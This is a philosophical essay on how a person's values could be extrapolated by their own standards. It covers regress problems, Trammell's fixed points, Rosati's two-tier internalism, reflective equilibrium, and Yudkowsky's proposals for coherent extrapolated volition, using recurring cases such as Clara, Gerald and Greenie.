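We might hope to avoid both the regress and the circle by starting with people as they are and checking every step as they improve. Suppose what is valuable for Clara is whatever ten copies of her would want after thinking for a thousand years. To guard against mistakes, no copy may take a step in its reasoning unless ten more copies would endorse that step after thinking about it for a thousand years.

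This sounds cautious, but it's unclear why there should be only ten copies. A hundred might notice something that ten had missed, and a billion years might be better than a thousand. The second team can also make mistakes, so perhaps a third team should check its steps. If each team of ten reasons in a hundred steps, and each step needs its own team to check it, the first team needs 1,000 copies to check its work, and those need another 100,000. If every team must wait for approval from the team above it, and there is always another team above, nobody can ever take the first step. Like the chain of people who borrow sugar, this regress is vicious because every member relies on the next.

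The difficulty is that this account defines what is valuable for Clara as whatever her ten copies conclude after a thousand years of thought. If eleven copies would have reached a different conclusion, then someone's choice of the number ten has helped to settle what is valuable for her, and it is hard to see how that number could have come from her standards. Clara might still reasonably prefer the copies' verdict to her own, just as someone who is ill can prefer a second opinion without asking for a hundredth.

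Perhaps the verdict would stop changing once there were enough copies, years and checks. We could then define Clara's values by the verdict that no further increase would alter. That would remove the arbitrary number, but only if the verdict did settle and didn't depend on how we increased the numbers. It might depend on that. Suppose, for illustration, that n copies who think for t years favour giving consistency a weight of n/(n + t). The weight approaches 1 if we keep adding copies while the number of years is fixed, but 0 if we keep adding years while the number of copies is fixed. Someone would have to decide which to increase first, or how fast to increase each, and Clara might want some copies to check that decision too.

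### Trammell's fixed points

Trammell (2021), in *Fixed-point solutions to the regress problem in normative uncertainty*, shows that an endless regress of doubts like Tarsney's can sometimes settle on a definite answer. Trammell considers a person who is unsure which act is best, which decision theory to use, how to act when unsure about decision theories, and so on without end. The person need not be certain of the right theory at any level. Even so, under certain conditions each act has one definite score for how good a choice it is for the person, given all these doubts.

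In one of his examples, an act is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1. The person is evenly divided between two theories. The first scores an act by its expected value, and the second, which is more cautious, averages the expected value and the worst possible value. At the first level, the theories give the act scores of 0.5 and 0.25. The person is still unsure which theory is right, so at the second level they apply both theories to those two scores. The first theory now gives 0.375, and the second averages that with the worst score, 0.25, to give 0.3125. At the third level the scores are about 0.344 and 0.328. The gap shrinks to a quarter of its size at each level, and both scores approach 1/3.

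Now suppose the alternative is a safe act, certain to be worth 1/3. At every level, the first theory still favours the risky act and the cautious one favours the safe act. Repeating the calculation a few times would never show that the two acts are equally good, but a short proof does.

To get a definite score for every act in general, Trammell needs several conditions:

- The person takes only finitely many theories seriously, and each theory gives every act a score.
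- All the scores are on one numerical scale, on which it makes sense to compare the differences between them.
- Small changes in the scores at one level make only small changes in the scores at the next.
- The final score is a genuine compromise. If all the theories at some level score an act at x or higher, and at least one scores it above x, the final score must be above x, and the same holds in the other direction. Trammell calls this the Dominance Principle.
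- The correct way of dealing with uncertainty is the same at every level.

The compromise condition lowers the highest score and raises the lowest at each successive level until they meet, and the condition about small changes prevents them from levelling off at different values. Trammell can drop that condition, along with the one about treating all levels alike, if the levels continue beyond all the finite numbers into the transfinite ordinals.

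The compromise condition excludes some familiar theories, including one that scores an act by its worst possible outcome. Trammell imagines someone who gives this theory a probability of 1% at every level and gives the expected-value theory the other 99%. Suppose an act has a 99% chance of being worth 1 and a 1% chance of being worth nothing. The expected-value theory scores it at 0.99 at the first level, 0.99² at the second and 0.99ᵏ at the kth. After a little over 900 levels the score is below 0.0001, so a guaranteed 0.0001 looks better. The worst-outcome theory determines the choice despite its low probability because it is applied at every level. If the person also gives some probability at every level to a theory that scores each act by its best possible outcome, the highest and lowest scores never change.

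Tarsney doubts that results like Trammell's can solve the regress problem in general. The rule of following the theory one finds most probable isn't a compromise between theories. Many moral theories don't score acts on a numerical scale, and some give no verdict on certain acts. Tarsney also thinks that a rational agent with no limits on its reasoning should probably give some credence to infinitely many theories, whose scores may have no upper or lower limit. These objections seem fair, but some people's doubts might still satisfy Trammell's conditions.

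Some of this transfers to extrapolating people by their own standards. Suppose Clara is unsure which of a few standards to use, and each supports giving the others some weight. The disagreement between them might then narrow as Trammell describes, even if none of them is certain to be correct. Gerald is a harder case because he won't let anything move him towards sympathy for the far bank, so on this matter his standard works like the uncompromising theories. Even for Clara, someone would have to find a common scale for how much better or worse each standard rates a given change to her.

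Another difficulty is that Trammell's levels describe the doubts of one person at one time. The person may consult theories at the hundredth level, but their confidence in those theories is the same as when they started. Extrapolation changes the person, and their later standards need not fall between the earlier ones. When f(w) = 3w² − 2w³, Clara moves from 0.45 to 0.43 and then to 0.39, so each new weight is outside the range of her earlier ones. The compromise condition prevents this kind of movement.

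Trammell also writes as a realist, assuming that each level has a correct theory the person can be unsure about. If only Clara's standards make a procedure right, we would have to interpret her degrees of confidence differently, perhaps as how strongly she endorses each standard. The calculation might still work, but its result would have authority only if she accepted compromise as the way to combine standards she endorses to different degrees.

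If Clara doubts whether the final verdict should be a compromise between her standards, Trammell's result doesn't apply to her until she resolves that doubt, and she can't use the result to resolve it. Trammell admits that people may rarely or never be certain of the assumptions he needs. Tarsney would instead exempt a single norm from the series, so that it applies to people whatever they believe about it. In both cases, the person's doubts about most standards can go on forever, because at least one standard has authority without approval from a higher level.

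## Stopping at the person's ordinary judgment

If some standard must have authority without approval from a higher level, it might be one that the person can use today. Gerald and his critics could argue forever about which wiser Gerald should choose between a year across the river and a year among the bigots. But we could also ask Gerald as he is now, when he has slept well and isn't drunk or in a rage, whose advice he would take. In *Internalism and the Good for a Person* (1996), Connie Rosati set out two-tier internalism, which gives this ordinary self an essential say.

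### The two tiers

*Internalism about a person's good* (Sarch 2010) defines internalism as roughly the view that something can improve a person's life in itself only if that person is capable of caring about it. The view is attractive because something a person could never care about hardly seems to be part of their good. But ignorance or confusion often keeps people from caring about what would be good for them. Internalists therefore tend to ask what people would care about in better conditions, and then they have to say which conditions are better.

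Rosati's answer combines two requirements, which Hawkins (2019), in *Internalism and Prudential Value*, sets out. Something can be good for a woman only if, for some set of ideal conditions C:

1. In C, if she considered her actual situation as someone about to step into it, she would want that thing for her actual self.
2. Under "ordinary optimal conditions", she cares about what she would want for herself in C.

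The phrase about stepping into the situation gives the ideal woman a stake in the actual woman's life. If she wanted leisure for herself but hard labour for her actual self, she would have to imagine doing that labour.

Ordinary optimal conditions are much less exotic than C. Hawkins describes them as the conditions in which most of us make judgments most of the time. They exclude being asleep, drunk, delusional, clinically depressed or in the grip of intense emotion. Rosati had already used the phrase in 1995 for the conditions of someone who is free of emotional distress and aware of the information available to her.

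Maria is the altruist whom a truthful novel would turn into an egoist. If we asked her on an ordinary morning whether she cares what she would want after a year of working in a hospital, she would probably say yes, even though she can't predict what that would be. If we asked the same about reading the novel, she would say no. So the hospital year passes the second requirement and the novel fails it. She might say yes to the novel if she were drunk and ready to try anything, but then she wouldn't be in ordinary optimal conditions. The egoist Maria could approve of the novel while sober, so the requirement has to concern Maria's ordinary judgment before she reads it.

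Maria needs only to care what her improved self would want for her, even if she doesn't see the value of everything it would want. If she then learned that it would want her to retrain as a nurse, she would have some motivation to do so, even if nursing had never appealed to her.

A defender of the own-standards reply can use the two-tier view to stop the regress. The regress argument depends on the premise that only improved standards can select an idealization procedure. On the two-tier view, Maria's unimproved standards can select one, provided she isn't drunk, delusional or overwhelmed by emotion when she applies them, so she doesn't need to be idealized before she chooses.

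### Whether "optimal" brings back the regress

Someone still has to decide which conditions are optimal. Some exclusions are easy to defend. A sleeping man makes no judgments and a delusional one gets ordinary facts wrong, so we can discount both without any view about what matters in life.

Intense emotion is a harder case. A widow may think that she saw what mattered in the weeks after the funeral, and that she has since gone back to worrying about small things. While grieving, she would want advice from a version of herself who had given up her career to be with her children, but when calm she would want it from one who had thought about her finances. If we let her decide which state is better for judging, we have to ask whether she was calm or grieving when she decided, and the regress starts again. If we decide for her, we are using our standards instead of hers.

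One way to stop the regress is to define "ordinary" by how often people are in a condition, which is a matter of fact and doesn't need anyone's approval. But this works badly for unusual people. If a man is depressed for ten months of the year, his usual condition is one that Rosati's list excludes. If we instead go by what is usual for everyone, we hold him to an average he never chose.

It seems better to admit that "optimal" contains a standard and argue that the standard is weak enough to need no further approval. The widow would agree, whether calm or grieving, that she shouldn't settle these matters while drunk. A short list of influences that a person would recognize as distortions in any reasonable mood can then end the regress for every question she would answer the same way in all those moods. The widow's answer about her career changes with her mood, and her ordinary judgment doesn't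 yet settle which improved self she should listen to.

### Errors that ordinary judgment leaves alone

Gerald is already calm, sober and well informed, so ordinary optimal conditions wouldn't correct his standards. Under those conditions he doesn't care what he would want after a year across the river, so on the two-tier view, what he would want then has no bearing on what is good for him. The view therefore leaves his standards as safe from correction as they were before.

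Walter's case depends on what "available information" means. The archives that show his father was an informer are open, and he could visit them this afternoon. If that makes the information available, the Walter whose judgment we consult already knows about his father. His ordinary judgment can then correct his false belief, but only because we have given him knowledge he would refuse. If available information covers only what he has already taken in, he can soberly say that he has no interest in what he would want after seeing the archives.

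Most people are probably easier to correct than Gerald or Walter, because the second requirement restricts only the conditions, not their results. Anyone who would listen to themselves after a year of honest thought has allowed that future self to reject almost any of their present opinions. They may be appalled by the advice, but they agreed to care about it before they knew what it would be.

### Hawkins on realized and possible goods

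Hawkins accepts that people's good must be connected to their psychology, but she thinks the two-tier view makes the connection in the wrong place. She separates goods a person has now from goods the person could have. Samia, for example, writes for a newspaper because she needs the money, but the work gives her no pleasure, leaves her depressed and drained, and seems worthless to her. It is hard to believe that writing is good in itself for Samia now, whatever an improved Samia might want for her.

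Hawkins derives a simpler constraint from such cases. If a person is aware of something, it can be good in itself for her at a given time only if she responds positively to it then, or has a continuing attachment to it, as people have to friends they aren't thinking about. If she is unaware of it, it can be good in itself for her only if she would have responded positively had she been aware. We have to imagine only that she notices the thing, so there is very little idealizing to argue about.

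This implies that a man too depressed to respond to anything doesn't currently benefit from his family's love. An objector says that he surely does. Hawkins accepts the implication and replies that missing out on such goods is part of what is so bad about depression. The man still has a strong reason to get treatment, because he could have many goods once he recovered.

For future goods, Hawkins doesn't think a person's present motivation places any constraint. Her example is Martha, an artist with recurring depressions that feed her work. A medication would end them and make healthy relationships possible, but it would alter her personality slightly and make her art much worse. Hawkins holds that if the medicated life would contain the most good, Martha has most reason to take the medication now, even if she knows what that life would be like, feels no pull towards it and can't identify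 with the woman who would live it.

Rosati's view was meant to supply an indirect link in cases like this, through Martha's interest in what an ideal Martha would want. Hawkins objects that no ideal conditions could be relied on to reveal the whole truth about a person's good, though she admits few people share this objection. She also argues that even if some conditions were reliable, not everyone would accept them. Maud, a religious ascetic, believes that pleasure comes from the devil. The conditions she treats as authoritative may differ from the ones Martha does, and both may differ from the reliable ones. The link would hold for everybody only if a single set of conditions were both reliable and universally accepted, and Hawkins thinks there is none.

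An own-standards theorist could reply that the conditions needn't be the same for everyone. The theorist would extrapolate Maud under the conditions Maud accepts and Martha under the conditions Martha accepts. This avoids the objection by giving up what Hawkins means by reliability, since there would then be no truth about Maud's good apart from what those conditions yield. If Maud accepts only conditions in which she keeps her view of the devil, her good may be a life with as little pleasure as possible. A theorist who finds that incredible needs a standard that Maud hasn't accepted.

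Hawkins's own constraint can't substitute for Rosati's as an answer to the charge that extrapolation replaces the person. Once Maria has become an egoist, she responds very positively to comfort and success, so they meet Hawkins's constraint. But Hawkins was asking what can be good for someone at the time they have it, and comfort and success could be good for the egoist even if she were a stranger to the original Maria.

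### Sarch's rejection of internalism

Sarch goes further and argues that we shouldn't believe internalism about a person's good at all. He finds that none of the five independent arguments that Rosati gives for it succeeds. He agrees with her that the two-tier version would be the best formulation of the idea, but argues that this version is false because no substantive theory of well-being is consistent with it.

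If hedonism is true, pleasure is good for Maud whether or not any version of her that she respects would want it, which conflicts with the two-tier view. But a theory built on people's own standards has trouble with a man who doesn't care what any improved version of himself would want. The two-tier view implies that nothing can be good for him, including relief from toothache. To avoid this, we could count his ordinary conditions as ideal for him. His good would then depend on what he wants when he is sober, with no further idealization.

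Sarch's conclusion would remove one reason for extrapolating people by their own standards, which is that nothing else could be good for them. But it would leave the reason that matters most here, which is to act on people's own volition. If pleasure is good for Maud whatever she thinks of it, an AI that made her pursue it would benefit her, but it wouldn't be acting on her volition.

### Greenie and her ideal selves

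Even a person who would accept some idealization may find that it yields several different idealized versions of them. Greenie, the environmentalist mentioned earlier who could become a conservationist or a saboteur, is an example from the debate about idealizing subjectivism. She could also become a marine biologist, a climate scientist in New York or a green-technology banker in Brussels, and a fully informed and coherent version of her could favour any of these lives.

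Information rules out some lives, since a person may learn that she would hate being famous, but it also adds others, because there are many things she has never tried and would love. Looking for the most coherent self doesn't narrow the candidates either. If coherence and simplicity are part of what makes a self ideal, all the candidates already have them.

A more promising tie-breaker is to prefer the ideal self closest to the actual Greenie. We would first have to decide whether to measure closeness by how many of her desires survive, how strong they are or how long she has had them, and several selves might still tie. We also idealized Greenie because some of her present attitudes rest on ignorance and confusion, so it is odd to favour a candidate for keeping as many of her attitudes as possible. She may care about some of them for good reasons, but then her standards favour the closer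 self for those reasons rather than for its closeness.

We could instead let the ideal selves vote on what the actual Greenie should do. The result then depends on the voting rule, as an invented election with nine ideal selves shows:

| Number of selves | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | sabotage | conservation | banking |
| 3 | banking | conservation | sabotage |
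| 2 | conservation | banking | sabotage |

If each self votes only for its first choice, sabotage wins with four votes, although five of the nine selves would prefer either of the other careers. A Borda count uses each self's whole ranking and, with three options, gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third. Conservation then wins with 11 points, and sabotage and banking get 8 each. Rules of this kind may tend to favour moderate options, which would reassure anyone worried about sabotage.

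But someone has to choose the rule, as in the club that couldn't agree on how to vote. Someone also has to decide how to count the selves. If four slightly different saboteurs get one vote each and a single conservationist gets one, the result depends on how finely we distinguish between hypothetical selves.

The critics of the democratic model who prefer to let Greenie choose object instead that a vote would separate people's reasons from what moves them, which subjectivists wanted to keep close together. Greenie could never work out the result for herself. An AI could count the votes for her, but the result might still not move her, because she would know that the selves in the majority had voted the same way on incompatible grounds.

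### Letting the actual self choose

On the trusteeship model, Greenie should do what one of her ideal selves would want her to do, the one she would choose to be if she could survey them all. The chosen self is a trustee rather than a delegate, so it governs in her interest as it understands it instead of carrying out her present wishes, many of which it has outgrown. Greenie is entirely free in choosing it. She might pick the climate scientist because that life is familiar, or the saboteur because she feels that this is what she has been looking for all along.

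People already do something like this when they choose a role model, or turn down a powerful job because of who they would have to become to succeed in it. Under the model, people can also be inconsistent over time. If Greenie chooses the banker's life on Monday, by Tuesday she has made promises and spent money. Tuesday's candidates are idealizations of a woman with those commitments, so she can't simply switch to the life that Monday's biologist recommended.

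An obvious objection to trusteeship is that it gives the final say to Greenie, whose ignorance and confusion were the reason for idealizing her. Defenders reply that every candidate is already free of ignorance and incoherence, and that idealization was meant only to remove these, not to pick one winner. They add that since all the candidates are rationally permissible, Greenie can't choose an irrational one, and that it is better for her to make the choice herself than to have a formula make it.

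This answer protects her from flawed candidates but not from a flawed way of choosing among them. Fred might make the same choice while he still hates Steve. Some fully informed, coherent versions of Fred would hate Steve too, and the actual Fred might choose one of them out of a hatred he wouldn't want to guide him. Rosati's view does better here because it at least requires the person to be calm. Trusteeship could add that requirement, but Fred may hate Steve calmly enough to meet it.

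The model also starts from a given list of candidates. Someone has to decide whether Maria's list includes the egoist she would become by reading the novel, and leaving that decision to a self on the list would be circular. Her choice must also be determinate. Defenders of trusteeship accept that their solution fails if Greenie would have no settled response to the candidates. Bob's moral parliament varied with the weather and his breakfast, so his choice of self might well vary with them too.

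### Advisers without authority

A still more radical position gives no ideal self any authority until the person grants it. Hypothetical selves are then advisers, and Clara can trust some more than others. She might trust a version of herself who had unlimited time to look at other people's lives but was no cleverer than she is. She might have much less trust in a version with a brain the size of a galaxy, particularly if it wanted to fill the universe with patterns of light whose value it couldn't explain to her. It is interesting that she would agree with it if she had such a brain, but on this view she still has to decide what to do about that.

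The best argument for this position concerns what happens once idealization is complete. Suppose Clara believes that she should do whatever she would do if she were fully informed, and she then becomes fully informed. By her own theory, she should now do whatever she would do in her current situation. But she is waiting to find out what she should do before she does it, and there is no better-informed Clara to imitate. She has to choose without a standard to follow, and that choice sets the standard.

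If even a fully informed Clara has to make such a choice, her present self may sometimes have to make one too. She might decide how much weight to give consistency without trying to predict what her ideal self would think. The decision would still be hers even if every way of idealizing her led to the same answer. For example, if every way of idealizing a man produced the same cruel person, the man could still refuse to be guided by that person.

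The argument has less force against theories based on desire. A fully informed Clara can find that she wants something without deciding to want it, so a theory that defers to her desires needn't leave her waiting. The position also needs to explain how a choice can create a standard without being arbitrary. Its defenders point out that Clara cares which way she goes, unlike someone picking between two identical boxes of cereal. That is a real difference, but they admit they have no full account of it.

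They do have a direct answer to the complaint that the flawed self ends up in charge. The present self has to decide whether to defer to a wiser one. If Clara hands everything over to an ideal adviser, she has still relied on her own judgment about whom to trust. They can add that she needn't decide in ignorance, since she can consult as many advisers as she likes and should often listen to those who know more.

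This is a good reply to anyone who thinks idealization could relieve people of responsibility for their values, but it doesn't show that they will use that responsibility well. Gerald can hear out the version of himself who spent a year across the river and dismiss him as soft. If Gerald's choice helps create the standard, he has made no mistake. His critics would have to find something else he already cares about that gives him a reason to listen.

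## Letting standards correct one another

Gerald's brother Hugh shares his contempt for the people on the far bank. But Hugh is also a magistrate who believes a court should treat people the same wherever they come from. He notices that he has fined a man from the far bank twice as much as a neighbour for the same offence. The fine was unjust by his standard for magistrates, even though he thinks people from the far bank deserve nothing better. Hugh can't keep both views as they are, and he can start revising them without first deciding which idealized Hugh to listen to.

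The regress argument assumes that no procedure can owe its rightness to itself, even indirectly, through other procedures. This seems obvious if we picture standards in a line, each approved by the next, but they might instead check one another, like the answers in a crossword. We may have to erase a word that looked right because it doesn't fit three others that cross it, and we can erase any of the others too.

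### Rules and judgments

Nelson Goodman described this kind of mutual correction for inference in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). We defend a particular inference by showing that it follows a rule we accept, and we defend the rule by showing that it yields inferences we accept. When the two conflict, we change whichever we are more willing to change. A man who thinks that whatever has happened every day so far will happen tomorrow could conclude that he will never die, and he should amend the rule rather than accept that conclusion. But if he feels sure after six reds at roulette that black is due, he should give up the inference, because it breaks rules of probability that he has much better reason to keep. Goodman admitted that this was circular but thought the circle was virtuous.

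John Rawls applied the idea to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called its goal reflective equilibrium, the state a person reaches after adjusting their principles and judgments until they agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* presents the search for it as an everyday practice. Many people already test a moral judgment by comparing it with their beliefs about similar cases and about wider moral and factual questions.

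Knight explains in *Reflective Equilibrium* that Rawls worried our judgments contain "irregularities and distortions", so we first have to make sure they are considered ones. Rawls would leave aside judgments we make hesitantly, when we are upset or frightened, or when we stand to gain from the answer.

Norman Daniels later developed a distinction between narrow and wide equilibrium. In a narrow equilibrium, a person's principles fit their considered judgments. In a wide one, the principles must also fit background theories, such as those about what people are like and what morality is for, and the person must have considered rival principles and the arguments for them. Hugh could reach a narrow equilibrium by deciding that courts may fine people from the far bank more heavily. To reach a wide one, he would have to reconcile this with his account of what courts are for, which might rule it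 out.

The same process can include standards of improvement. Clara wanted to settle conflicts among her moral views in favour of the simplest principle, until she learned that this principle gives everyone's interests equal weight. If she lived by it, her children would matter to her no more than strangers do. She thinks this would make her worse, so she has to revise either that judgment or her trust in simplicity. She realizes that she trusted simplicity because it had helped her catch herself making excuses, and she doesn't think that loving her children is an excuse. So she keeps simplicity as a test for excuses and stops applying it to her attachments. If she then finds that the new standard also lets her give jobs to her friends, she may have to revise it again.

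Clara can now be wrong about how to improve. This was impossible when her present standards were used to evaluate everything else but were not themselves evaluated. An AI extrapolating her could treat her old trust in simplicity as a mistake by her own standards.

Standards keep their priority over other wishes even if Clara's love for her children can overturn one of them. Clara thinks she would be worse without that love, so it comes with a judgment about how she should change, and she is correcting one standard of improvement with another. Harriet doesn't think she would be worse without her malice towards her co-worker, so her malice is not a standard and can't overturn her scruple against it.

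Mutual correction also requires more than self-approval, which almost any procedure can achieve. The victim brainwashed into making paperclips approved of the process only because of attitudes it gave her. Clara's new view of simplicity, however, had to fit attitudes she already had, and it might not have fitted them.

### A first draft that people can rewrite

Yudkowsky planned something similar for a machine. The programmers write the initial dynamic as a first draft, which they can tinker with for years and which may make some obvious improvements to itself. They then use it to ask increasingly general questions. They ask which dynamic for extrapolating volitions people would want, then what the code of a benevolent AI should look like, and finally just what code humanity wants to run. The first draft doesn't have to be right, but it has to work well enough to answer these questions, because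 the process can't start from nothing.

The questions must not presuppose their own answers. Yudkowsky invents the word "flongy" and points out that you can't ask which definition of flongy you would choose if you were flongier. His repeated question about wisdom avoids this circularity because it starts from a self who merely knows more and thinks faster. As the question is repeated, the answers may eventually stop changing.

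Some mistakes in a first draft would prevent people from correcting it later, so Yudkowsky tries to avoid these. He considers an AI that gives each individual their own extrapolated wish. If the programmers chose the wrong rules for how individuals may affect one another, nobody could change them afterwards, because no collective procedure would remain for doing so. A collective procedure could still decide to turn itself into an individual one, so he chooses the collective version, although he admits that this would be wrong if libertarianism is correct. He is also wary of a rule that requires compromise, because people would have to compromise on how to remove it.

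This advice also applies to individuals. Walter wanted to remove his capacity to doubt his father before reading anything, a step he could never correct afterwards. An AI that avoided such steps would not start with that one. But a preference for reversible steps is itself a standard, and Walter does not hold it. To apply it to him, the AI would need to find support for it elsewhere in his outlook, such as regret about earlier decisions he couldn't undo.

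Even well-made first drafts may lead to different final procedures, as different starting weights did for Clara, and Yudkowsky accepts this. He says the programmers' choices might depend on a science fiction novel or a bird chirping at their window, and that small things have large effects in life generally. The first draft surely has to depend on something. But if a particular endpoint is taken to represent Clara only because a bird chirped, she can reasonably object that the chirp influenced the result more than she did.

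### Using a mind to examine that mind

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* defends this approach for beliefs. He asks why he expects the sun to rise tomorrow. It has always risen before, but that is a reason only if the future resembles the past, and his main evidence for this is that it has so far. If every belief needs a justification, the chain of justifications has no obvious end.

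He answers that they needn't end at an assumption nobody may question. He can ask how well the principle of preferring simple theories has worked, and whether this looks like a universe where it would work. He can examine his own brain, which evolved for life on the savanna rather than for mathematics, and find particular reasons to distrust it. He has only that same brain to do all this with. If one of his principles turns out to be flawed, he should change it and then re-examine everything using the new one.

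To show that this does not justify all circular reasoning, Yudkowsky imagines a sheet of paper with two sentences on it. The first is that everything on the sheet is true, and the second is that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. If believing such a sheet were a way to learn things, people could discover the masses of atoms without observing anything. Nothing in the paper's history explains why it would be right, whereas natural selection helps explain why a brain might be roughly right about its surroundings. Yudkowsky thinks people can use common sense to distinguish this kind of reflective loop from a circular argument, though he offers no test and concedes that stubborn people will misuse the distinction.

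Yudkowsky describes imaginary minds which believe that the more often something happens, the less likely it is to happen again. Asked why they rely on a principle that always fails, they reply that it has never worked before, which by their principle is a reason to expect it to work now. They approve of their own way of reasoning by its own standards, just as we approve of ours, so approval under self-examination isn't enough even for beliefs. He answers that natural selection would quickly have eliminated such minds, so we have some reason to think that ours are different.

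This answer probably doesn't carry over to values. A creature that expects food never to be where it has always been will soon starve, but Gerald can despise the people across the river all his life without anything going wrong by his own standards. Natural selection may even have favoured such contempt. The essay's last advice, to aim at winning rather than at consistency, is sound for beliefs because everyone can agree that winning involves getting the facts right. But Gerald and his critics disagree about what winning would be.

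A different part of the essay, about how people lose their religious faith, applies better here. They begin to question their faith while they still believe, without first entering a neutral state of mind. They notice that the prayers of people much worthier than themselves go unanswered, or that the story of creation and damnation makes little sense even on its own terms. Hugh noticed the two fines in the same way, while he still felt contempt. He didn't need to be wiser to do this, only to apply one of his views where he had not applied it before.

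### Bad starting points

Hugh had a standard of fairness to apply, but Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath, in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010), consider someone who has no such standard. He judges, calmly and after due thought, that people are sometimes morally required to kill at random, and he adjusts his other views to fit. If the conditions in which someone makes a judgment determine whether it counts as considered, he has used the method of reflective equilibrium faultlessly. We could admit only reasonable judgments, but then someone has to identify them before the method begins, and that seems to be most of the task.

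One could reply that the method itself excludes some bad endpoints, though it excludes very few. Since it sets aside judgments that people make in fear, nobody could use it in a society that kept everyone terrified, so anyone who thinks people ought to use it has a reason not to recommend such a society. That reason doesn't count against Gerald's outlook, which leaves people plenty of time to reflect calmly.

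Supporters of wide equilibrium have a better reply, that background theories can push someone a long way from where they started. Millgram (2014), in *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium*, finds it plausible that philosophers moved from narrow to wide equilibrium to forestall the complaint that the method is too conservative. He also argues, however, that appeals to reflective equilibrium won't achieve what most of its supporters expect. But Gerald would choose his background theories too. He could come to believe that morality exists to help each community hold together, and his contempt would then fit his theory as well as his judgments.

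Baumberger and Brun, who use reflective equilibrium in an account of understanding, agree that coherence alone is not enough. They also require that enough of the resulting commitments have some credibility that doesn't come from fitting with the others. In the crossword, an answer has to fit its clue as well as the words that cross it. This requirement is sensible when we want to understand something that exists independently of us, but it is less clear what a subjectivist could use as the clue. If a commitment is independently credible because the person would hold it even if it supported nothing else, then Clara's love for her children and Gerald's contempt both qualify.

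The filter for considered judgments raises the same question. Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, describes considered judgments as those made "under idealized circumstances and without errors", so some idealizing has happened before any adjustment starts. A defender can reply that the filter is open to correction too. Someone who discounts the judgments she makes when angry may notice that she has always stood by her angry judgments about bullying, and may decide to count those. The filter is then not a fixed first standard, but she needed some filter to begin, and a different one might have led her to different judgments.

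Yudkowsky suggests a way to look for standards that could get people out of very bad starting points. He imagines al-Qaeda terrorists who are programming a superintelligence and worry about getting it wrong by their own standards. They ask what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew with the same task. He would ignore them if they told him to follow the Qur'an, so they need general advice that could free someone from errors he doesn't know he has. Yudkowsky thinks they would tell him to rely on what he would want if he knew more and had thought longer. They should then take this advice themselves, since they may also be making errors.

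Gerald could try the same exercise. If a man on the far bank despised Gerald's town, Gerald would probably advise him to live in the town for a year. The same advice implies that Gerald should spend a year on the far bank. This is a good argument because it relies on advice he would sincerely give. He can still answer that his town deserves respect and the far bank does not. The exercise helps only people who accept that their own mistakes might be as deep as those they see in others, and Gerald could be in perfect equilibrium without accepting this.

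### What decides the balance

Hugh could restore consistency after the two fines by giving up either his contempt or his belief in equal treatment. In Baumberger and Brun's terms, a position in equilibrium has to withstand a "conservative" pull from the commitments a person began with and a "progressive" pull from epistemic goals. Clara feels the first when she thinks of her children and the second when she wants a simpler view. The equilibrium she reaches depends on how strong each pull is.

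One suggestion is to weigh standards against one another as we do in subjects where we can check the results. If preferring simple theories to scattered observations has worked well in physics, perhaps Clara should give simplicity the same weight in ethics. But physicists have reason to value simplicity because it has helped them find the truth. If there is no independent truth about value, simplicity has no such record in ethics, and Clara may wonder why she should discount her concern for her children as she would an awkward measurement. A realist can defend the suggestion more easily, but would still need some reason to think that moral truths are as simple as physical ones.

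Clara could instead let the method settle the weight by choosing whichever weight fits best with everything else she thinks. But to judge which fits best, she has to decide how much a neat fit counts against a loss elsewhere, and that is the weight she was trying to find.

Even with fixed weights, the order in which Clara learns things can matter. Suppose she is inclined to think that distance makes no difference to what we owe people, and she is going to read two memoirs, one by an aid worker and the other by a woman whose parents neglected her because they were always busy helping strangers abroad. If Clara reads the aid worker first, she may find that her principle explains a great deal and come to rely on it. When she then reads the daughter's memoir, she feels sorry for her but sees the neglect as a sad consequence of doing the right thing. If she reads the daughter first, she gives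 up the principle before she has come to rely on it, and she later admires the aid worker as someone who did more than anyone could ask.

Both Claras have read the same books, and each has made her views fit together. Rereading may not bring them closer, because each now reads with standards her first reading helped to form. We could ask Clara which order she would prefer, but she can't judge that well without knowing what is in the books, and by then she has already read them in some order.

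### Hoping for convergence

Perhaps these differences fade as people go on reflecting. The order in which Clara reads memoirs matters after two, but it might not after two thousand, and versions of her that began with different books, filters and weights might become much alike. If so, the procedure an AI started with would matter little. Nobody has shown whether people converge in this way.

An AI could look for convergence by trying several procedures, but this creates a temptation to keep trying until one gives a welcome answer. To limit this danger when seeking agreement among people, Yudkowsky would let the AI search a small number of plausible definitions of what humanity wants, provided that it looks only for agreement, takes the first adequate result and doesn't manufacture agreement where none exists. He suggests varying how far the AI extrapolates and trying two orders of evaluation.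 If neither works, the AI should conclude that humankind doesn't want anything in the relevant sense. He is nearly as strict with programmers who dislike the outcome. He would allow them about three attempts, or roughly 1.6 bits of influence over the future (log₂ 3). But he thinks they should rethink their whole strategy as soon as the first attempt fails, and should be extremely reluctant to try sixteen in search of a good outcome.

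On this view, if an AI tried a few reasonable procedures on Clara and got conflicting answers, it should report that she has no volition on the matter. That seems more honest than choosing the answer its designers like best.

Convergence would not always be reassuring, either. Some idea might be so captivating that every version of Clara who learns enough gives up everything else for it, however hard she tries to guard against it. Their agreement would then show how captivating the idea is. A realist who thought the idea false could say that all the Claras had gone wrong. A subjectivist who defines what is valuable for Clara as whatever her extrapolations converge on can't say this, even though the present Clara might very much want someone to say it.

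### Living with several answers

If the procedures don't converge, we might accept that. Some men are clearly bald although no exact number of hairs separates the bald from the rest, and Clara may likewise have a volition even if its boundaries are vague. Several endpoints may also be good enough. Clara might think that any of her reflective selves would use great power better than she would today, much as a sick person can do better with any of three competent doctors than by treating herself. An AI that followed one of these selves would help her, even though it might equally well have followed another.

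Yudkowsky also reduces the number of questions that need answers. He expects people to want something like emergency first aid from CEV, and he thinks an AI could provide this by finding measures acceptable across the whole range of possible extrapolations, without working out the best decision for any one person. It would leave options open where the extrapolations diverge. This is sensible for much of what Clara is undecided about, but some decisions can't be postponed. Her children are growing up now, and if half of her reflective selves would put them first and half would not, an AI still affects them by doing nothing until she decides.

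Another proposal for CEV gives all the endpoints a say. It borrows Nick Bostrom's idea of a moral parliament, but the members represent versions of the person instead of moral theories. The AI models many Claras, who start from different times in her life and develop along different paths. It then seats some of them in a parliament, where they vote and trade with one another to decide what the AI should do for her.

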